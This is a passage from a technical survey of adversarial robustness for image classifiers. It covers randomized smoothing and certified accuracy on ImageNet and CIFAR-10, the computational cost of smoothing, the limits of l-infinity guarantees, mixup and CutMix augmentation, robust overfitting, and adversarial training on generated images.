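### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size, apart from the 0.1% chance of error on each image. It is therefore generally lower than robust accuracy for the same classifier.

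The figures below are for ImageNet, and each comes from the best noise level for that radius. "Clean" is the accuracy that the classifier used at radius 0.5 achieves on unmodified images. Horváth and colleagues' method averages several networks.

| Method | Year | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lécuyer and colleagues | 2019 | 33% | 16% | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
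| Salman and colleagues | 2020 | 60% | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Horváth and colleagues | 2022 | 65.6% | 57.0% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2025 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Carlini and colleagues' method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 14 percentage points but did worse than earlier methods at 3.0. They attribute this to the diffusion model adding objects that were not in the image when noise is high. The number of noisy copies they classified probably contributed too. They used 10,000 per image, so certifying a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1 requires the classifier to mislabel no more than three. With 100,000 copies it could mislabel about 100, which is more than three times the error rate.

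The last row comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They adapt the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes through adversarial training on the noise instead of the image. For each training image, they draw noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and train the classifier on the result.

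Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures here, but they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the sampling error on the 74% is more than four points. The fairest comparison is with their own test of Carlini and colleagues' approach, which used a classifier fine-tuned on randomly noised and denoised images and scored 68% at radius 0.5, 59% at 1.0 and 22% at 3.0. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier, which was larger and pre-trained on more data, reached 65.5% and 35.5% at the same radii.

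Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to both denoise and classify. The network learns to represent a picture the same way at different noise levels. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than Carlini and colleagues', and the largest gain, 11.6%, is at a large radius.

Every row of the table mixes several classifiers, because a defender who has to pick one noise level cannot reach all of its figures. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results for each level show what the choice costs:

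| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because the number of draws limits the radius that can be guaranteed. With 10,000 draws, the largest radius is about 3.2σ, or 0.8 at the lowest noise level. The classifier alone scored 88.6% on clean images, and the noise lowers that by almost six points at the lowest level and nearly 29 at the highest.

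Choosing σ separately for each image would avoid some of this loss, but the theorem requires σ to be the same for x and x + δ. If σ depended on the image, an attacker might change σ by perturbing the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by also smoothing the choice of σ. One smoothed classifier picks σ and certifies a radius within which that choice cannot change. A second uses that σ to classify the image and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. The paper reports ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation when classifying.

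Some papers, including Hedayatnia and colleagues', also report the average certified radius over all test images. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average is a misleading measure of robustness. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.76σ to its radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 on a hard one adds only 0.25σ. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an unlimited radius on the images it gets right. The paper also found that existing training methods had raised the average while making hard images less robust.

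### The cost of many noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, and 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image. Diffusion models add to this time. DensePure, which runs several denoising steps and votes on each copy, took 52 minutes for one ImageNet image when Lei and colleagues tested it with 10,000 copies on an A800 processor. Their own combined network cut computation by an average factor of 85 compared with Carlini and colleagues' method.

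Other ways to reduce computation also have drawbacks. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that use fewer noisy copies for easy images or reuse results between related classifiers, but these methods still need many copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation, but their guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over images and not for each image separately.

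*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network near each image. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast and, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, certified accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best sampling method it tested. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so these accuracies cannot be compared with the ℓ2 results above. The guarantee also seems to depend on how accurate the linear approximation is, which could explain part of the improvement.

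*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a certificate that needs no random sampling, objects that smoothing can certify an image wrongly. It argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes far more computation. The claim about computation seems overstated, because if all the draws agree, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the draws needed for the same radius. The thousands of passes that smoothing needs in the first place are the more serious obstacle.

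### Weak guarantees against small changes everywhere

An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 on a 224 × 224 colour photograph guarantees very little against an attacker who may change every pixel. If all 150,528 colour values change by the same amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is 388 times that amount, so the guarantee covers changes of only 0.003 per value, less than 1/255. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. The 74% certified accuracy is for a radius of 0.5, which covers uniform changes of about a third of 1/255.

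The guarantee means more on CIFAR-10 because its images are small. A radius of 1.0 covers changes of about 4.6/255 to every value, a little over half the usual budget.

To certify 4/255 on the photograph with p_A = 0.99, a defender would need σ of about 2.6, but Carlini and colleagues' clean accuracy had already fallen to 60% at σ = 1. Other kinds of noise don't avoid the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ budget ε for every possible classifier must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of colour values. They conclude that the noise eventually overwhelms the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly finds that Gaussian noise is essentially the best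 choice as d grows.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise, which softens this result. Doubling the width and height doubles √d, and so doubles the noise needed for a fixed ℓ∞ budget. But averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the larger picture can tolerate at least twice as much, as long as the object is recognisable without its finest detail. Higher resolution therefore doesn't make the ℓ∞ guarantee worse, but it doesn't make 4/255 achievable either.

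Blum and colleagues' proof applies to guarantees that must hold for every possible classifier. It does not cover certificates that use a network's internal structure, such as LipNeXt's limit on how fast the network's output can change. But those certificates require a specially built network, whereas smoothing can certify any classifier that recognises noisy or denoised pictures.

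## Data augmentation during training

Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier worked only because they had trained it on noisy images. Researchers have used such data augmentation against adversarial perturbations in two ways. Some trained a classifier on augmented images alone, hoping this would make it robust. Others combined augmentation with adversarial training, which perturbs each image before the network learns from it.

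### Flips, crops and noise

Flips and random crops train a network to recognise a dog when it faces the other way or sits nearer the edge of the image. Researchers rarely count them as a defence, because most image classifiers already train with them and still fail under PGD attacks.

Adding Gaussian noise to training images rarely moves them far in the direction an attacker would choose, although it does cover the area around each image, where adversarial images also lie. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a total of about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, which is three times the length of the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows (1.74). But in any one direction, the noise typically moves the image by only 0.1. The attacker can move it 17 times as far in the most damaging direction, to a point where the network will almost never have seen a training image.

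The results are consistent with this. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy digits gave little or no protection. Akhtar and Mian wrote in 2018 that augmentation helped "only slightly", and their example was Gaussian noise.

### Mixup and CutMix

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion:

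x̃ = λ · xᵢ + (1 − λ) · xⱼ

ỹ = λ · yᵢ + (1 − λ) · yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two random training images, and yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, written as lists with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With λ = 0.7, a dog image blended with a cat image gets the label "70% dog, 30% cat". The program draws a new λ between 0 and 1 for each blend.

Mixup should make a network's predictions change steadily along the line between two images. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Between training images, a network trained with mixup made fewer predictions that matched neither image's label than one trained without it, and its gradients were smaller.

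A rough calculation shows why this might help against an attacker. If two CIFAR-10 images typically differ by 0.25 in each colour value, the Euclidean distance between them is about 14. A perturbation of length 1.74 covers an eighth of that distance. If the "dog" score fell steadily from 1 at the dog image to 0 at the cat image, and at the same rate in every other direction, the attacker could lower it only to about 0.87.

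However, mixup encourages this gentle slope only along the lines between images. Photographs differ mostly in broad shapes and shading, so moving along these lines adds little of the fine pixel patterns that perturbations probably rely on. The score can still change steeply when those patterns are added.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image covers. A related method, Cutout, blanks out part of the image. Both are meant to stop the network from relying on one distinctive detail, such as a dog's nose.

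Zhang and colleagues tested mixup on ImageNet with ResNet-101 networks and a perturbation budget of 4 per pixel, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale. The clean figures in the table are for the same architecture after 200 epochs and may come from separate training runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| One step, transferred from another network | 43.0% | 54.0% |
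| Ten steps, transferred from another network | 42.7% | 59.1% |
| One step, white-box | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| Ten steps, white-box | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Under the white-box one-step attack, the mixup network was 2.7 times as accurate as the ordinary one, but the ten-step attack reduced the accuracy of both to almost zero. On the more lenient top-5 measure, the mixup network did slightly worse under the ten-step attack, with 4.2% accuracy against 6.6%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither network resists this attack, but still conclude that mixup makes networks significantly more robust in the white-box setting. The results on transferred attacks are better evidence for mixup, but those attackers had no access to the network under test.

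### Later tests of blended images

Most later papers on blending also used the one-step attack. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes it as the usual test and calls the results inconclusive. Methods that blend whole images did best on CIFAR-100, but SaliencyMix, which pastes patches, did best on ImageNet. *SaliencyMix* (2020) reports a lead of 1.96 points over CutMix on ImageNet under the one-step attack. Mixup's lead of more than 15 points disappeared when the attacker took ten steps, so this much smaller lead is very weak evidence of robustness.

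*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) instead attacked its networks with PGD, using 10 and 100 steps at budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, apparently in the ℓ2 norm. The networks were ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of augmentation: flips, crops and similar changes; mixup; and images generated by a GAN. For each kind, the share of altered training images ranged from 0% to 100% in increments of ten points.

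Flips and crops lowered clean error the most. Mixup lowered it somewhat but significantly increased error under attack. The GAN images barely improved clean accuracy but gave some of the lowest errors under attack. These differences were clearest when the attack used ten steps and shrank as it became stronger, because all the networks were vulnerable.

The paper also measured how stable each network's predictions were by moving each image a fixed distance in 1,000 random directions and counting how often the predicted label changed. Around test images, the mixup networks changed their predictions more often than the others, and the difference grew with the share of blended training images. Mixup was supposed to make predictions smoother. Zhang and colleagues had measured smoothness between training images, and the two results are compatible if mixup smooths predictions there but not immediately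 around a new image.

In *Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019), a ResNet-50 trained with mixup scored 93.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images, but only 3.6% under ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and 3.1% under 200 steps. Training on altered images can do a little better, as it did for the classifier inside ME-Net. Tramèr and colleagues could not push that classifier's accuracy below 10%, but this is still far below what adversarial training achieves.

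### Mixup at test time

Pang and colleagues argued that a mixup-trained network's linear behaviour would be more useful if the defence also blended images at test time. Their method blends the incoming image with a clean image from a stored set, classifies the result, repeats this with other stored images and averages the answers:

x̃ = λ · x + (1 − λ) · x_s

They expected blending to help in two ways. It shrinks the perturbation along with the image, so with λ = 0.6, the value used in the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, a change of 8/255 becomes 4.8/255. It also makes the perturbation act on a different picture each time, often one that looks nothing like the original.

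If the network were perfectly linear between images, a clean dog image would keep 60% of the "dog" score, and the stored images would spread the other 40% over the remaining classes. With nine other classes, each would get about 4%, so "dog" would still have by far the highest score. The main version of the method also excludes stored images of the class the network first predicted. If an attack makes the network label the dog a cat, no cat images go into the blends, so the stored images don't add to the "cat" score.

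The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker does not know about the blending. Interpolated adversarial training combines adversarial training with mixup.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup training | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| The same, with blending at test time | 83.9% | 18.3% |
| Ordinary training, with blending at test time | 81.6% | 6.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 89.7% | 42.5% |
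| The same, with blending at test time | 84.2% | 63.3% |

Blending helped the ordinary network much less than the mixup network, which supports the explanation based on linearity. But blending was no better than earlier random transformations. When Pang and colleagues put those in front of the same mixup network, they got 19.1% with Xie and colleagues' resizing and padding and 28.3% with Guo and colleagues' method.

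Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack, described earlier, reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the 42.5% baseline. The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points and requires classifying 15 blends for every picture.

### Robust overfitting

Augmentation is more useful as a source of images for adversarial training, because adversarially trained networks overfit badly. An ordinary network usually keeps improving on new images, or at least gets no worse, even after it has memorised its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that an adversarially trained network's accuracy on new adversarial images eventually falls as training continues.

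Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training, using a ten-step PGD attack. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the training set, as is standard. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it on every dataset they tried.

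| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The "best" column slightly overstates robustness, because the highest accuracy was selected using the test images themselves. Ten-step PGD is also a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Neither problem could explain a fall as large as the one on ImageNet.

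The simplest remedy is early stopping, keeping the network from the point in training where its robust accuracy was highest. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, was regarded as a substantial advance for its reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on stopping early, and that training to the end gave 49.4%. Mądry and colleagues' original method, also stopped early, matched the reported figure. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping could account for almost all the recent gains over plain adversarial training.

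They then tried other remedies. Lowering the learning rate more gradually only made the decline smoother, and changing the size of the network did not prevent it. Cutout, mixup and penalties on large weights all reduced the overfitting to some degree, but none did better than early stopping alone. Combining them with early stopping rarely added much.

Mixup's failure here is surprising, because it prevents memorisation in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with half of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without mixup, test error rose from 18.8% at its best to 44.6% at the end of training, as the network memorised the wrong labels. With strong mixup, it rose only from 11.3% to 12.7%. Preventing a network from memorising labels evidently doesn't stop it from overfitting to the perturbed versions of its training images.

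The one exception was semi-supervised learning, which adds extra unlabelled images. Its test accuracy varied widely between training passes, but was sometimes higher than early stopping alone could achieve.

### Augmentation inside adversarial training

A program that combines data augmentation with adversarial training can augment each image and then attack it, or attack the image and then augment the result. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) compared the two orders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

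| What the training program blended | Clean | One step | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images, with mixup | 74.0% | 45.7% | 39.9% |
| Clean images, with mixup | 62.7% | 43.2% | 40.9% |
| Adversarial images, with CutMix | 72.2% | 45.8% | 40.6% |
| Clean images, with CutMix | 62.6% | 43.0% | 40.7% |

Blending adversarial images scores two or three points higher under the one-step attack, while blending clean images scores higher by a point or less under PGD. The paper favours blending clean images, but this lowers clean accuracy by about ten points for a tiny gain. It also concludes that using these methods directly cannot improve robustness, and attributes this to adversarially trained networks relying mainly on low-frequency information (broad shapes and shading rather than fine detail).

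*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports better results with CutMix for networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without extra data. The networks were tested with AutoAttack plus a multi-targeted attack, which aims at each wrong label in turn. Compared with standard padding and cropping, CutMix raised robust accuracy by at least 2.90 points at every network size. Mixup added only 0.91 points.

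AutoAugment and RandAugment, which apply combinations of transformations such as rotations and colour changes, raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. As in the tests without adversarial training, an augmentation that improves clean accuracy may reduce accuracy under attack.

Differences in training recipes probably explain much of the disagreement about CutMix. Results depend on when training stops and on whether the final network uses the weights from the last step or an average over many steps. Averaging smooths out swings like those Rice and colleagues saw. It should also work better alongside augmentation, because an average of overfitted weights is unlikely to be robust, and augmentation may leave more good weights to average by delaying overfitting.

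Augmentation also seems to help fast adversarial training, which saves compute by using one-step attacks. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) added Cutout, mixup, CutMix and AutoAugment to such a method, and all four improved robustness under PGD and AutoAttack. The paper attributes this to the training attack succeeding more often on augmented images, which gave the network harder examples. Many-step PGD training already uses strong attacks, so it has less to gain from this effect.

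### Extra images, real and generated

CutMix and mixup only combine images already in the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a network trained for 200 epochs processes each one 200 times. Crops and flips change the images slightly, but a picture of a dog still shows the same dog in the same pose.

Adding new images addresses this more directly. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* reached 66.56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by combining its training method with images from outside the dataset, beating the previous record by 0.68 points. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.04% under the same attack, though the difference of more than 22 points also reflects larger networks and better training.

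Collecting more real images is often impractical, but a generative model can produce as many as the defender wants. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* used a GAN to make 200 images for each of the 50,000 training images. The resulting 10 million images were enough to train a network for 200 epochs of 50,000 images without repeating one. These networks still failed under strong attacks because they did not use adversarial training. Generated images could also be used in adversarial training, where memorisation is most harmful, and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* tried this with images from several generative models.

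A generator trained only on the same 50,000 images can still help because it can produce new combinations of poses, colours and backgrounds, even though it cannot add information that those images lack. The classifier then has no fixed set of images to memorise, so it has to find a rule that holds for all the combinations.

Adversarial training on generated images works only if the images are good enough. If the generator draws a blurry animal and labels it a dog, training teaches the network to output "dog" for every perturbation of that image within the budget. Diffusion models should cause less of the trouble that Jalal and colleagues had with GAN images, because diffusion images are more realistic.

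### Why the gains survive adaptive attacks

The same generative model can purify images or generate training data, but a purifier runs it on every incoming image. This is why DiffPure's measured accuracy depended so much on the attacker's gradients.

A network trained on generated images does not use the generator at test time, so an attacker has no random draws or denoising steps to work around. The attacker can compute the exact gradient with one backward pass, so PGD and AutoAttack work as intended. A poor generator can lower the network's accuracy, but it cannot hide the gradients.

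Training can still produce misleading gradients, as happened when Mądry and colleagues trained on images from one-step attacks with a large perturbation budget. Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from "catastrophic overfitting", which researchers have seen only in one-step adversarial training. A network trained on augmented images therefore still needs testing with many-step attacks, but the standard ones are usually adequate.

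Mądry and colleagues' network lost only a few points under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network that beat Nguyen and colleagues' purifier under PGD also needs only one classifier pass per image.
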